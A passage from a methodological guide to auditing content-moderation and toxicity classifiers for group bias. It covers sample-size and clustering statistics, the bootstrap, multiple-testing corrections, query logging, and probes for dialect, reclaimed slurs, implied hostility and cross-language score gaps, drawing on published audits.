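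Ignoring the clusters makes a result look far more certain than it is. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. Even a tiny correlation matters when the clusters are large. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined two models whose results on a test differed by 6.6 percentage points. Confirming that gap would take 432 questions if they were independent, but 13,621 after allowing for their grouping into 14 subjects, even though the correlation within subjects was only 0.036. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues had only ten templates, so their significance tests probably overstate the certainty of the results if they treated each sentence as independent.

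Flips need a different version of the calculation. Let a be the share of pairs in which the classifier flags only the "deaf" version, and b the share in which it flags only the "French" one. Then

number of independent pairs = 2.80² × (a + b − (a − b)²) / (a − b)²

If a is 5% and b is 2%, the audit needs about 600 pairs. Kotawala describes an easy mistake, which is to take the number per group from an online calculator for unpaired samples and reduce it to allow for the pairing. In one worked example this gave 515 pairs, about half the 1,028 needed.

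The auditor can use McNemar's test to check whether flips favour one direction. It treats each flip as a coin toss, because an unbiased classifier should flip either way equally often. Six flips in the same direction are the fewest that can reach significance at the 5% level, since a fair coin would produce such a run with probability 2/64, or 3%. Two flips that agree, as in the five-seed example, are therefore no evidence of a direction. A fair coin would give a split as lopsided as the earlier 28 out of 30 less than once in a million attempts. This test, too, assumes one pair per seed.

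### Resampling the seeds

The easiest way to respect the clusters is to average the changes within each seed first, and then treat every seed as a single observation. For a mean change this is all an auditor needs. LabelDist and ScoreRange have no such simple formula for the standard error, but the *bootstrap* works for them. It imitates the luck of the draw by drawing new samples from the seeds the auditor already has:

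1. From the list of 200 seeds, draw 200 at random with replacement, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Take along every variant of each seed drawn, with its original score.
3. Calculate the measure on this new sample.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and sort the results.
5. Cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% confidence interval.

Drawing individual pairs instead of whole seeds would split the clusters and make the interval too narrow. For templates, the auditor draws whole templates in the same way.

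Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when the sample is tiny. With the five seeds and a threshold of 0.7, only seed 4 is ever flagged. About a third of the bootstrap samples would not include it, which would leave LabelDist undefined. Ten templates are also too few. The interval also covers only the variation that comes from drawing these seeds rather than others like them. If the seeds are a random sample of the newspaper's comments, the interval applies to the comments in which the terms fit. Templates are not a random sample, so their interval doesn't account for how the result might differ if someone else had written them.

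### Many groups, and a difference worth finding

An audit of six groups tests six differences. If the classifier treats all the groups alike and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 1 − 0.95⁶, or 26%. Testing all 24 of the groups' terms separately raises that chance to 71%. Several standard corrections reduce this risk. Suppose the six p-values are 0.004, 0.009, 0.012, 0.03, 0.045 and 0.60.

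Without a correction, five groups would show a significant difference. The *Bonferroni* correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, here six, so only p-values up to 0.0083 count as significant. This leaves one group. *Holm's* method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, then 0.05/4, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. It leaves three groups and protects just as well against even one false alarm. The *Benjamini–Hochberg* method is less strict, aiming only to keep the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings below 5%. It leaves four groups.

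Holm's method suits an audit whose results will be used to accuse a company of bias against particular groups, and Benjamini–Hochberg suits a first search for problems to investigate further. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, applies both and also calculates clustered standard errors. It was written to compare language models, but an auditor can enter the two versions of the texts as if they were two models. The correction has to include every comparison the auditor made, not only those that look interesting. Correcting also raises the number of pairs needed, from 441 to about 680 to keep 80% power for each of six groups under Bonferroni.

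A statistically significant difference may be too small to matter. With tens of thousands of pairs, a mean change of 0.003 could be significant in any of these tests. The auditor should therefore decide on the smallest difference of practical interest, and record it, before sending the probes. Real comments can help with this choice, even without labels. Suppose a newspaper has 10,000 comments about deafness and flags those that score 0.7 or more. If 40 of them score between 0.68 and 0.70, raising every score by 0.02 would flag about 40 more comments, which the newspaper may find tolerable. It may not tolerate the same increase if 400 comments score in that range.

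The confidence interval supports one of three conclusions. When δ is 0.02, an interval from 0.03 to 0.06 means the difference is large enough to matter. An interval from −0.005 to 0.012 rules out a mean difference of practical interest on these probes. An interval from −0.01 to 0.07 is inconclusive, and the auditor needs more seeds. Too often, people report this last result as "no bias found". Hartmann and colleagues were more careful when they had very few sentences for disability and the averages varied widely, and said that no robust conclusion was possible.

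### Sending the queries

In 2024, OpenAI's endpoint accepted 25 queries a second, Amazon's service 20 and Google's 10. At OpenAI's rate, the 6,440 probes recommended earlier would take just over four minutes. Limits change, so the auditor should look up the current ones and make the script wait and retry when the service rejects a query. Anyone still auditing Perspective needs to finish before Jigsaw closes it, because missing scores can't be collected afterwards.

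The script should send all versions of a seed one after another, in random order, and shuffle the seeds. If it sent all the texts about French people on Monday and all those about deaf people on Tuesday, an update to the classifier on Monday night could look like bias.

Before the main run, the auditor should send 50 probes ten times each to check whether the scores vary. If they never change, one query per text is enough. If they vary, as they may with a guard model that picks its answers at random from several likely ones, the auditor can average repeated scores for each text. In Miller's example with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one reduced the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Repeats reduce only the randomness of the answers, so ten scores for one comment still count as one comment towards the sample size. Miller also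 advises against lowering a model's randomness setting just to get steadier results, since this changes the behaviour under test. The auditor should use the same setting as the site.

**Length.** Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation doesn't mention, according to the review by Hartmann and colleagues. If the identity term comes after that point, both versions get the same score and the classifier appears to treat them fairly. Adding an obvious insult to the end of a long, harmless text is a simple way to test for such a limit. If the score doesn't change, the classifier probably didn't process the insult. Some services may accept long texts but work better on shorter ones. OpenAI recommended about 2,000 characters when the 2025 audit described its endpoint.

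**Categories.** OpenAI's endpoint returns a flag and a score for each category, plus an overall flag. The auditor should count flips in the overall flag if the site acts on it, or measure the hate score if the site applies its own threshold to that score. In their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues used the highest of the relevant category scores. This is sensible when several categories lead to the same action, but the highest score may be for harassment in one version of a text and for hate in the other. The auditor can check for this if all the category scores are saved. If a query fails and returns an error instead of scores, the script must record the result as missing, because a zero would make the text look perfectly harmless.

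**Versions.** Results can change substantially when a provider retrains its model. Hartmann and colleagues' review describes a case in which researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Some providers give their models dated names, such as omni-moderation-2024-09-26 in OpenAI's *omni moderation information for developers*. Other names, including OpenAI's "latest" option, may stay the same when the model changes. The auditor should test whichever option the site uses, and send the same 50 texts at the start and end of every session to detect a change. Hartmann and colleagues repeated their main experiments on the five services after about three months and got consistent results.

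For every query, the log should contain the exact text, the seed and pair numbers, the date and time, the model name requested and any name returned, and the complete response. Another auditor can then recalculate every measure at any threshold without sending new queries.

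## Testing what word swaps miss: dialect, reclaimed words, implied hostility and other languages

Word swaps show how a classifier treats comments about a group, but very little about how it treats people who write in a dialect, use a slur as a term of friendship, or swear in Hindi. They can also miss abuse that the classifier fails to flag no matter which group is named. These problems need different probes, and many auditors don't have the knowledge to write them.

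### Dialect

To test for dialect bias, the auditor needs the same message in two dialects. *How AI Fails* pairs the African American English "She at the library studying" with "She is at the library studying", and "I ain't bothering nobody" with "I am not bothering anyone". All four sentences are harmless, so any flag is a false positive.

The study's figures, however, come from separate samples of tweets and not from pairs like these. It used a public collection in which a statistical model had estimated the dialect of each tweet. From the tweets with a probability above 80%, it took 10,000 in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English, and sent them to Toxic-BERT. The average scores were very different:

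| Score | African American English | Standard American English | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.279 | 0.148 | 1.9 |
| Obscene | 0.186 | 0.077 | 2.4 |
| Insult | 0.117 | 0.043 | 2.7 |
| Identity hate | 0.046 | 0.005 | 8.7 |

Dialect may explain much of this, but the tweets also differ in content. One tweet in standard English cheers for a football team, while one in African American English complains that somebody calls people ugly. If one sample contained more insults and swearing, even an accurate classifier would score it higher. The study reports a higher "false positive rate" for African American English at every threshold between the extremes, but it states its assumption that all 20,000 tweets were harmless. Its curves therefore show how often the classifier flagged tweets in each sample, whether or not the flags were correct.

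The median score for the African American English tweets was only about 0.05, so a minority of high-scoring tweets must account for most of the gap. Speakers of the dialect could read 200 of the high-scoring tweets and judge how many are abusive.

*Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) tested several filters on matched versions of the same prompts. GPT-5.4 rewrote each of 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless image-generator prompts in five dialects. NSFW-T, an open filter, wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. But the rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell to 8.0% for Jamaican English.

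OpenAI's moderation endpoint made the opposite mistake. It caught 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English but only 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. An auditor therefore needs both harmful and harmless pairs, and can't assume a result for one dialect holds for another.

A classifier may react to dialect spellings simply because they are unusual. To check this, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts until a language model's numerical representation of the text had shifted as far as it did for the dialect version. In the most extreme case, the dialect changed the error rate by 28 percentage points more than the typos did. Auditors can easily add typos when testing a toxicity classifier, and doing so serves the same purpose as swapping "French" for "tall". The results apply to image prompts, which are full of phrases like "35mm lens"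 and don't resemble comments under a newspaper article.

### Who should write the dialect versions

One of GPT-5.4's rewrites has light "comin' through da window", which reads like a caricature. Another describes an exhausted boy as "tired as hell", adding a mild swear word. Kim and colleagues checked the rewrites by having a second model translate them back into standard English and comparing meaning and toxicity with the original. This catches rewrites that change the meaning, but a caricature can still translate back accurately. If a classifier flags only the caricature, the auditor will report a bias that may not affect any real user. The audit could also miss a real bias if the classifier passes the caricature but flags what people actually write.

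Software can produce dialect text by rule instead. The tools used in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection* (Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, 2024) include Multi-VALUE, which has rules for 189 grammatical features across 50 English dialects. Rules are easy to repeat and inspect, so they are useful for finding which feature raises a score. They don't show which features people would use together in a comment. For Bengali, Faisal and colleagues asked a speaker from Dhaka to rephrase sentences aloud, as in casual conversation, and transcribed the recordings with software. This gives more natural wording, but one person can't represent a whole dialect and the transcription may add mistakes.

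For most audits, it's better to start with real text in the dialect. The auditor collects about 50 harmless comments from speakers who agree to their use, and asks a speaker who also knows standard English well to rewrite them in it, keeping the topic, any swearing and the strength of feeling the same. A second speaker then checks whether people would post both versions where the classifier will be used, and whether one is ruder than the other. People who don't know the dialect are poor judges of which is ruder. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 finding that annotators with higher scores on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

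The auditor should compare the classifier's decisions pair by pair, because overall accuracy can hide differences. Faisal and colleagues measured "dialectal consistency" by comparing a model's accuracy on the standard language with its accuracy on each dialect. Two of their three models scored above 98% but agreed with human ratings only about half the time. A model could score 100% on this measure by making as many mistakes in the dialect as in the standard language, even if the mistakes were on completely different messages.

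### Reclaimed words

Some communities use slurs among themselves with pride or affection, although outsiders use the same words to attack them. Chance and Chang tested whether language models and moderation systems can distinguish these uses. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men and the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. They counted a post as reclaimed if the majority of these labellers saw pride or in-group familiarity in it, and as derogatory otherwise.

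They tested four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective. They measured agreement with the annotators using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is complete. Kappa ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across the three slurs. For the n-word, it was negative for nearly every system and never above 0.04.

About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right 59% of the time. Only two systems did better, and only after receiving definitions of the two uses. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post and classified about 37% of all posts correctly.

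Some of these results are hard to interpret. WildGuard's makers designed it to check requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang counted its "harmful request" flag as a judgement that a slur was derogatory. Chance and Chang also describe OpenAI's moderation model as returning only scores, but report written answers from it. The general-purpose models date from around 2024, so newer ones may do better. The evidence that systems flag reclaimed uses too often is stronger, because several systems with different kinds of output do this.

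### When the text doesn't settle the label

The annotators also had information the systems lacked. Their question began "Suppose the author is in-group", while the basic prompt for the language models said nothing about the author. Even an excellent reader might have disagreed with the annotators without that information. Chance and Chang tried a second prompt that included this assumption and defined both uses. With it, GPT-4o and Gemma 2 agreed with the annotators more often, but Llama 3 and WildChat did worse, so the missing information can't be the only problem.

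A classifier that sees only the text can't solve this. Suppose people post the same sentence 100 times, 80 times as a joke between gay friends and 20 times as abuse from strangers. The classifier has to give all 100 posts the same score. If that score is above the threshold, the site gets 80 false positives, and if it is below, the site gets 20 false negatives.

This sentence therefore can't serve as a known-answer test. The auditor should keep two sets of probes:

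- **Texts that settle the label.** Somebody reports having been called the word on a bus, explains its history, or says that it is what they call themselves. If the site's rules allow these uses, a flag is a false positive. If the rules ban the word altogether, the flag is correct.
- **Texts that depend on the speaker.** The auditor can report how many of them the classifier flags, but not how many of those flags are wrong. If the number is high, the site may want a person to review such posts before removing them.

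Some systems, such as guard models, can accept information about the speaker, so the auditor can add a sentence about who wrote the post and see whether the verdict changes. This test is worth doing only if the site would supply that information when using the model. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues recommend that its successors take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation, but warn that this means holding more personal data about vulnerable people.

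### Harmless sentences with sensitive words

In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) used texts of the first kind to audit AutoMod, a tool that streamers on Twitch can use to filter their live chat. They set up private streams, turned the filters for discrimination and slurs to the maximum, and used automated accounts to send more than 107,000 comments from four public datasets.

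To test harmless uses, the researchers chose 20 sensitive words or phrases and had GPT-4o write educational or empowering sentences with them. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a medium setting and 98.5% at the maximum. Twitch's guidelines allow such words in an empowering context when the intent is clear, so the researchers could judge AutoMod by the site's rule rather than one of their own. Because all the sentences came from only 20 starting phrases, the percentages are less precise than the number of sentences suggests.

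The same audit showed that AutoMod was reacting to slurs. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive messages that AutoMod had let through, none of which contained a slur, and replaced the targeted group's ordinary name with a slur. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The messages were offensive before the change, so AutoMod should have blocked the originals too. An auditor can repeat this test with a few dozen messages.

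Testing a live site is more complicated than sending texts to a classifier. Twitch repeatedly banned the researchers' accounts, and they needed 30 in total. Some messages, including more than half of the hateful ones about sex, sexuality and gender, disappeared before AutoMod could act on them, probably because another filter had caught them. An auditor who counts only what appears in the chat could mistake messages blocked by a simple word list for ones blocked by the classifier.

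### Implied hostility and known-answer tests

AutoMod caught 22% of the hateful messages overall, but only 7% and 6% in the two datasets of implied hate, which consist largely of stereotypes and insinuations. To find such misses, the auditor needs test sentences whose correct labels are already known, starting with ones that are clearly hostile but contain no slur or swear word.

The best-known collection is the English test suite *HateCheck*. To decide what to test, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. They drew up 59 candidate tests and kept 29, leaving out any for which people disagreed about the right answer. Eighteen of the tests contain only hateful sentences, and the other 11 use non-hateful sentences that resemble hate, such as "No Muslim deserves to die", which shares most of its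 words with a threat.

Five trained annotators judged each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, the researchers removed the sentence and all others from the same template. This left 3,728 sentences. They then tested two commercial services, Perspective in December 2020 and SiftNinja in January 2021. The table shows the share that each got right in a few of the tests:

| Test | Example | Hateful? | Perspective | SiftNinja |
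|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied contempt | "[Group] belong in a zoo." | Yes | 85.0% | 0.0% |
| Slur used as an attack | "You are just a [slur] to me." | Yes | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Reclaimed slur | A slur used among friends | No | 28.4% | 18.5% |
| Hateful statement negated | "No [group] deserves to die." | No | 3.8% | 96.2% |
| Hate quoted to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | No | 15.6% | 79.8% |
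| Neutral mention | "I live with two [group]." | No | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| All hateful sentences | | Yes | 89.5% | 9.0% |
| All other sentences | | No | 48.2% | 86.6% |

SiftNinja would have done well in an audit that used only word swaps. It flagged none of the 140 sentences in the test of implied contempt, so changing the group named could not have changed its verdict. It also got every neutral mention right, because it flagged very little. Known-answer tests showed that it missed 91% of the hateful sentences.

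Perspective had the opposite problem: it caught most hate but also flagged most of the sentences arguing against it. On sentences built from identical templates, its accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups, so comparing groups would have been unlikely to reveal this weakness too. These results are almost six years old and can't be used to choose a service today, but they show why an auditor needs to test both hateful sentences and harmless ones that resemble them.

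### Whose definition is in the answer key?

In a known-answer test, the labels depend on the test author's definition. HateCheck, by Röttger and colleagues, defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at someone for belonging to one. By this definition, "You make me sick" and "Death to all capitalists" are not hateful. A newspaper that forbids all abuse would want its classifier to flag both, but HateCheck would count those flags as mistakes.

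Of the 1,165 sentences that HateCheck labels as not hateful, 127 insult or threaten individuals or attack groups such as artists and capitalists. A site that bans such abuse would have to change those labels, and one that also bans swearing would have to change another 100. An auditor should check HateCheck's 29 tests against the site's rules, change labels where they differ, and drop the tests that don't apply. This takes an hour or two.

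Good results on HateCheck are weak evidence of quality. Röttger and colleagues caution that passing a test shows only that the classifier doesn't have that weakness. They left out humour because whether a joke is hateful depends on people's values, but many hostile comments on real forums are jokes. HateCheck's examples of implied hostility, such as comparing people to zoo animals, are also not very subtle. The sentences have been public since 2020, so developers may have trained newer classifiers on them.

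It's therefore worth adding new sentences based on what people say about the groups on the site. Members of those groups usually know the stereotypes best. On a forum for deaf gamers, they might suggest "Nobody wants a teammate who needs everything written down for them." A harmless version to pair with it would be "Nobody minds a teammate who needs everything written down for them." The site's moderators can check that its rules forbid the first sentence and allow the second. The auditor settles both labels before seeing any scores.

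Twenty such pairs for each group are enough to find a serious weakness but not to rule one out. If a classifier catches all 20 hostile sentences, it could still miss up to 14% of similar ones, at 95% confidence. If it catches all of 100 sentences, the limit falls to 3%. Both figures assume the sentences are a random sample of hostile comments. They aren't, so the classifier may miss more in practice.

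### Finding the words that matter in another country

An auditor who doesn't know a place won't know which words to test. In *Detecting Cross-Geographic Biases in Toxicity Modeling on Social Media*, Ghosh, Baker and colleagues (2021) developed a way to find such words in unlabelled posts. They used 73 million tweets from India, Pakistan, Nigeria, Ghana, Jamaica, Mexico and the Philippines, and tested Perspective.

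The first phase looks for words that are unusually common in the tweets that Perspective scored as toxic:

1. Score every tweet and divide each country's tweets into toxic and non-toxic, according to the classifier.
2. Find the words that occur more often in the toxic tweets than in the others.
3. Keep only words that are more common in that country's toxic tweets than in those of all seven countries together. This removes swear words that people use everywhere.

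This produced between 260 words for Jamaica and 666 for India. Some were insults, and others were words such as "Muslims" that often appear near insults.

The second phase tests what each word does to the score. The researchers wrote 33 sentences about a "person", from "I am going to the movies with a person" to "I really hate it when person is there". They replaced "person" with each word in turn and used a program to group words with similar effects. The Indian words fell into four groups:

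- "Muslim", "Hindu" and "feminist" raised the scores of many sentences, especially those in the middle of the scale.
- Common English insults such as "scumbag" raised every sentence to a very high score.
- Some local insults, such as "presstitutes" for journalists, raised scores less than their meaning would justify.
- The remaining words had almost no effect. This group contained harmless words like "child", but also "congi", an insult for supporters of the Congress Party.

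The scores can't separate "child" from "congi", so Ghosh and colleagues asked people in each country. Five local raters judged each of 250 words, giving only 1,250 judgements per country, compared with roughly ten million tweets from most of the countries. Indian raters found the words in the first group no more offensive than those in the last, which suggests that Perspective should not have reacted to them. Nigerian raters found the first group more offensive than the researchers had expected, so an outsider's guess would have been misleading there. Even local raters may be unrepresentative, and the researchers suspected that their Indian raters overrepresented the middle class and upper castes.

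A newspaper or forum can use the same method on its own comments, comparing them with comments from a more general site. Because the first phase starts from the classifier's own scores, the method will miss insults that the classifier doesn't recognise unless people often use them alongside words that it does. The auditor should also ask a few local readers which insults are missing from the list.

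Examples from India show both kinds of error. Perspective gave "You are a Tamilian!" a score of 0.74 and "You are a Californian!" 0.17. It underrated the Hindi insult mentioned earlier, scoring it 0.10 and the English equivalent 0.97. These scores are more than five years old, but pairing insults across two languages is still a useful test of any classifier. A bilingual reader can write 50 pairs in an afternoon.

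### Comparing whole languages

A classifier can also score text in one language consistently higher than the same text in another. In *Toxic Bias*, Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2023) found that Perspective does this with German. They machine-translated a random sample of 10,000 German tweets about Covid vaccines into English and scored both versions. The German version typically scored 0.085 higher. At a threshold of 0.7, a site would have removed about ten times as many German tweets as translations. Across the thresholds they tried, it would typically have removed more than four times as many.

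Machine translation might have softened the tweets by leaving out slang and swearing. Nogara and colleagues therefore also translated Italian tweets into English, and the scores hardly changed. When they translated Italian tweets into German, the results were similar to those for the original German tweets. Summaries of Wikipedia articles also scored higher in German than in English, although hardly anybody would find them toxic. An auditor should copy this design and translate in both directions, because a gap that appears in only one direction may come from the translation.

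More than 10% of the German scores also took one of just ten values, matching to eight decimal places. In other languages, no single value was anywhere near as common. The researchers couldn't find the cause, but repeated values like these suggest a fault in the model. Anyone can check for them without translations or labels.

Before testing a language, the auditor should check that the classifier supports it. Detoxify covers seven languages and Perspective 18, according to Hartmann and colleagues. A classifier that supports a standard language may still work poorly on its dialects. Kim and colleagues found that OpenAI's endpoint missed more harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German, and more in Egyptian Arabic than in Modern Standard Arabic.

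*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) provides ready-made tests in ten languages, adapted from HateCheck. Native-speaking experts wrote its 36,582 sentences by hand, according to *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). The suite leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of the languages have no direct equivalents for the English examples. A community may still have its own reclaimed words, which an auditor would have to ask about.

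*SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) provides tests in Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese. Local experts used each country's laws to decide which groups to include. For example, the Thai tests cover vulnerable workers, and the Tagalog and Vietnamese tests cover people living with HIV. Language models drafted translations of 655 templates, and native speakers corrected them or wrote their own. Three native speakers then checked each of 16,415 finished sentences, and the researchers kept the 13,579 that passed.

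They also had a language model write sentences from scratch. Native speakers approved 72% of a sample of these, compared with 83% of the translated sentences, and often found the Indonesian ones unnatural. A native speaker should therefore read any machine-written probe before the auditor uses it.

Ng and colleagues tested general-purpose language models, not ready-made toxicity classifiers. OpenAI's o3 did best, with an F1 score of 89 out of 100 in Indonesian and 83 in Tagalog, while DeepSeek scored 74 and 66. The models did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate to condemn it. Perspective also got most sentences of this kind wrong in 2020. An auditor can send the same public sentences to a toxicity classifier, after adjusting the labels to the site's rules. The tests don't cover sentences that mix two languages, which are common online in the region, so a site whose users write that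 way needs to add some.

The table below lists the probes for each problem and the people whose knowledge the auditor needs:

| Worry | Probe | Human knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier flags harmless comments in a dialect, or misses abuse in it | The same message in both dialects, with random typos as a baseline | Speakers who can say whether a version is natural and equally rude |
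| It flags reclaimed words | Sentences that make the speaker's meaning clear, kept apart from those that depend on who is speaking | Members of the community, and the site's rule on slurs |
| It reacts only to slurs | The same hostile message with and without a slur | Someone who can confirm that both versions break the rules |
| It misses implied hostility | Known-answer tests without slurs or swearing | People who know the stereotypes, and the site's definition of toxicity |
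| It flags people who object to abuse | Sentences that quote, deny or condemn hate | Moderators who know what the site allows |
| It misunderstands local words | Words from unlabelled posts, placed in mild and harsh sentences | Local raters who can judge how offensive each word is |
| It scores one language higher than another | The same messages in both languages, translated in both directions | Bilingual readers who can check the tone of the translations |

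## Whether different probes would give a different answer

Two auditors can follow the same procedure and still write different probe sentences. If one finds that comments about deaf people score 0.08 higher and the other finds no difference, the disagreement probably comes more from their sentences than from the classifier. A confidence interval doesn't account for this, so the auditor has to vary the probes deliberately and check whether the result holds.

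### The same templates in other words

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) wrote 43 new versions of five of Jigsaw's templates. For example, "[name] is a [adjective] [identity]" became "[name] can be described as a [adjective] [identity]". Other versions changed the tense, replaced a word with a synonym or only added an exclamation mark. A small group of experts voted on which versions to keep. The researchers then tested a toxicity classifier they had made by fine-tuning RoBERTa, an open language model, on 95,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

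The adjective or verb settles whether each sentence is toxic, so the templates supply their own labels. To measure bias, the researchers added up how far each identity term's error rate was from the overall rate:

false positive sum = Σ |FPR − FPRᵢ|
false negative sum = Σ |FNR − FNRᵢ|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the harmless sentences, and FPRᵢ is the rate on those containing the term i. FNR and FNRᵢ are the corresponding false negative rates on the toxic sentences. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 10% of the harmless sentences for each of three terms and 50% for a fourth. If each term has the same number of sentences, the overall rate is 20%, and the differences between each term's rate and the overall rate add up to 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3, or 0.6. Eight terms with the same pattern would give 1.2, so sums from audits with lists of different lengths are comparable only after each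 is divided by its number of terms.

Rewording reduced the false positive sum from 7.69 to 5.78 and raised the false negative sum from 1.22 to 2.77. The sentence counts imply 50 identity terms. On average, then, a term's false positive rate was 15 percentage points from the overall rate with the original wording and 12 points with the new ones. For false negatives, the average distance rose from 2.4 to 5.5 points. The changes varied a lot between templates:

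| Template | Sentences | False positive sum, original | Reworded | False negative sum, original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [name] is a [adjective] [identity] | 72,000 | 7.52 | 5.65 | 1.21 | 2.80 |
| Being [identity] is [adjective] | 1,600 | 3.71 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 3.42 |
| You are a [adjective] [identity] | 1,600 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| [verb] [identity] | 400 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 5.60 | 2.19 |
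| I am / I hate [identity] | 100 | 1.96 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.41 |
| All | 75,700 | 7.69 | 5.78 | 1.22 | 2.77 |

The first template supplies 95% of the sentences, so the totals mostly reflect that template. Without it, the original false positive sum would be about 11.1, a bigger change than rewording all five templates made.

The last template has the opposite problem, with only one harmless and one toxic sentence for each term. The formula gives a false positive sum of 1.96 if the classifier wrongly flags one of the 50 sentences beginning "I am". If it flagged all 50, the sum would be zero, because every term would have the same false positive rate of 100%.

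These changes could affect which classifier someone buys. A developer who required a false positive sum below 6 would reject this classifier based on the original templates but accept it based on the reworded ones. The original wording of the main template was not unusual, since its false positive sum was less than one standard deviation (1.98) above the average for the reworded versions.

Seshadri and colleagues found similar instability in other tasks. In sentiment analysis, 13 of 40 rewordings changed the verdict on whether a template showed a gender bias, and one of them reversed the direction of the bias. In a test of which gender a language model associated with positive traits, changing "is" to "was" raised the share of traits linked to men from 22% to 67%, while changing it to "can be described as" lowered the share to 6%. They concluded that results depend heavily on the templates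 chosen, and that small differences in phrasing could change which model people pick as "least biased". They recommend handcrafted test sets such as HateCheck, or much more varied templates.

Some of the rewordings may have changed more than the phrasing, though. Several added "person" after the identity term, and many readers find "a gay" ruder than "a gay person", so a good classifier might reasonably score the two versions differently. The experiment also covered only one toxicity classifier, which was not a commercial product. Achara and Chhabra later found that rewording comments changes how often commercial services flag them, but they did not measure whether the gap between groups changed too. There is therefore good evidence that wording matters, but weaker evidence about how much it would change a bias audit of a ready-made classifier.

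### Swapped pairs compared with labelled texts

In *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann and colleagues audited services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Perspective. The audit allows a more direct comparison because they tested the same services on both labelled texts and paired probes. They sent more than five million queries and studied eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people.

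They used four labelled datasets, each with about as many hateful texts as harmless ones. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly explicit hate. ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written, and the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contain more stereotypes and insinuation. The results differed greatly between datasets:

| Service | Civil Comments: false positives | False negatives | SBIC: false positives | False negatives |
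|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Amazon's excellent result on Civil Comments may not reflect how well its service would do on other data. In their 2024 workshop paper, Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained the service on Civil Comments.

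For each group, they also calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. On Civil Comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective all had their lowest AUC on texts about LGBTQIA+ people, but on HateXplain, Amazon and OpenAI had their highest AUC on those texts. The results of a labelled evaluation can therefore depend on the dataset, just as probe results can depend on wording, so an auditor who finds that probes and labels disagree shouldn't assume that the labels are right.

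The paired probes mentioned earlier, 25,738 from Jigsaw's templates and 9,190 from real posts, were made with 34 pairs of neutral terms. The workshop paper lists MegaSpeech as the source of the posts, but the 2025 paper lists HateXplain. In the 2025 paper's breakdown by group, more than half of the template pairs are about LGBTQIA+ people and none are about disability. Of the pairs from real posts, 4,140 are about Muslims, 45 about Latinx people and 31 about disability.

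The table compares the results on these pairs with those on labelled texts:

| Texts about | Labelled texts | Paired probes |
|---|---|---|
| LGBTQIA+ people | Too much harmless content flagged, and veiled hatred missed | Higher scores than for straight people, on every service and in both sets |
| Black people | Too much harmless content flagged | Only slightly higher scores than for white people |
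| Asian and Latinx people | More hatred missed, especially by Microsoft | Little increase, and Latinx terms often scored lower than white ones |
| Disabled people | Much hatred missed by most services | Too few pairs to tell |
| Muslims, on Google's service | Very high false positive rate | No large increase |
| Muslims and Jewish people, on Amazon's service | Fairly accurate on Civil Comments | The largest increase of any service, but only in harmless texts |

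The two methods agree most closely about LGBTQIA+ people, but only on false positives. Neutral swaps can't reveal missed insinuations, so an auditor who used only the pairs would have found only the false positives. Amazon's results don't necessarily conflict, because a higher score causes an error only if it pushes a harmless text over the threshold.

Google's results on Muslims are harder to explain. Hartmann and colleagues suggest that related words such as "Islam" caused the false positives. That could be true for the templates, where "Muslim" was the only term for Muslims that they swapped. But for the real posts, they also paired "Islam" with "Christianity", so that word can't be the full explanation there.

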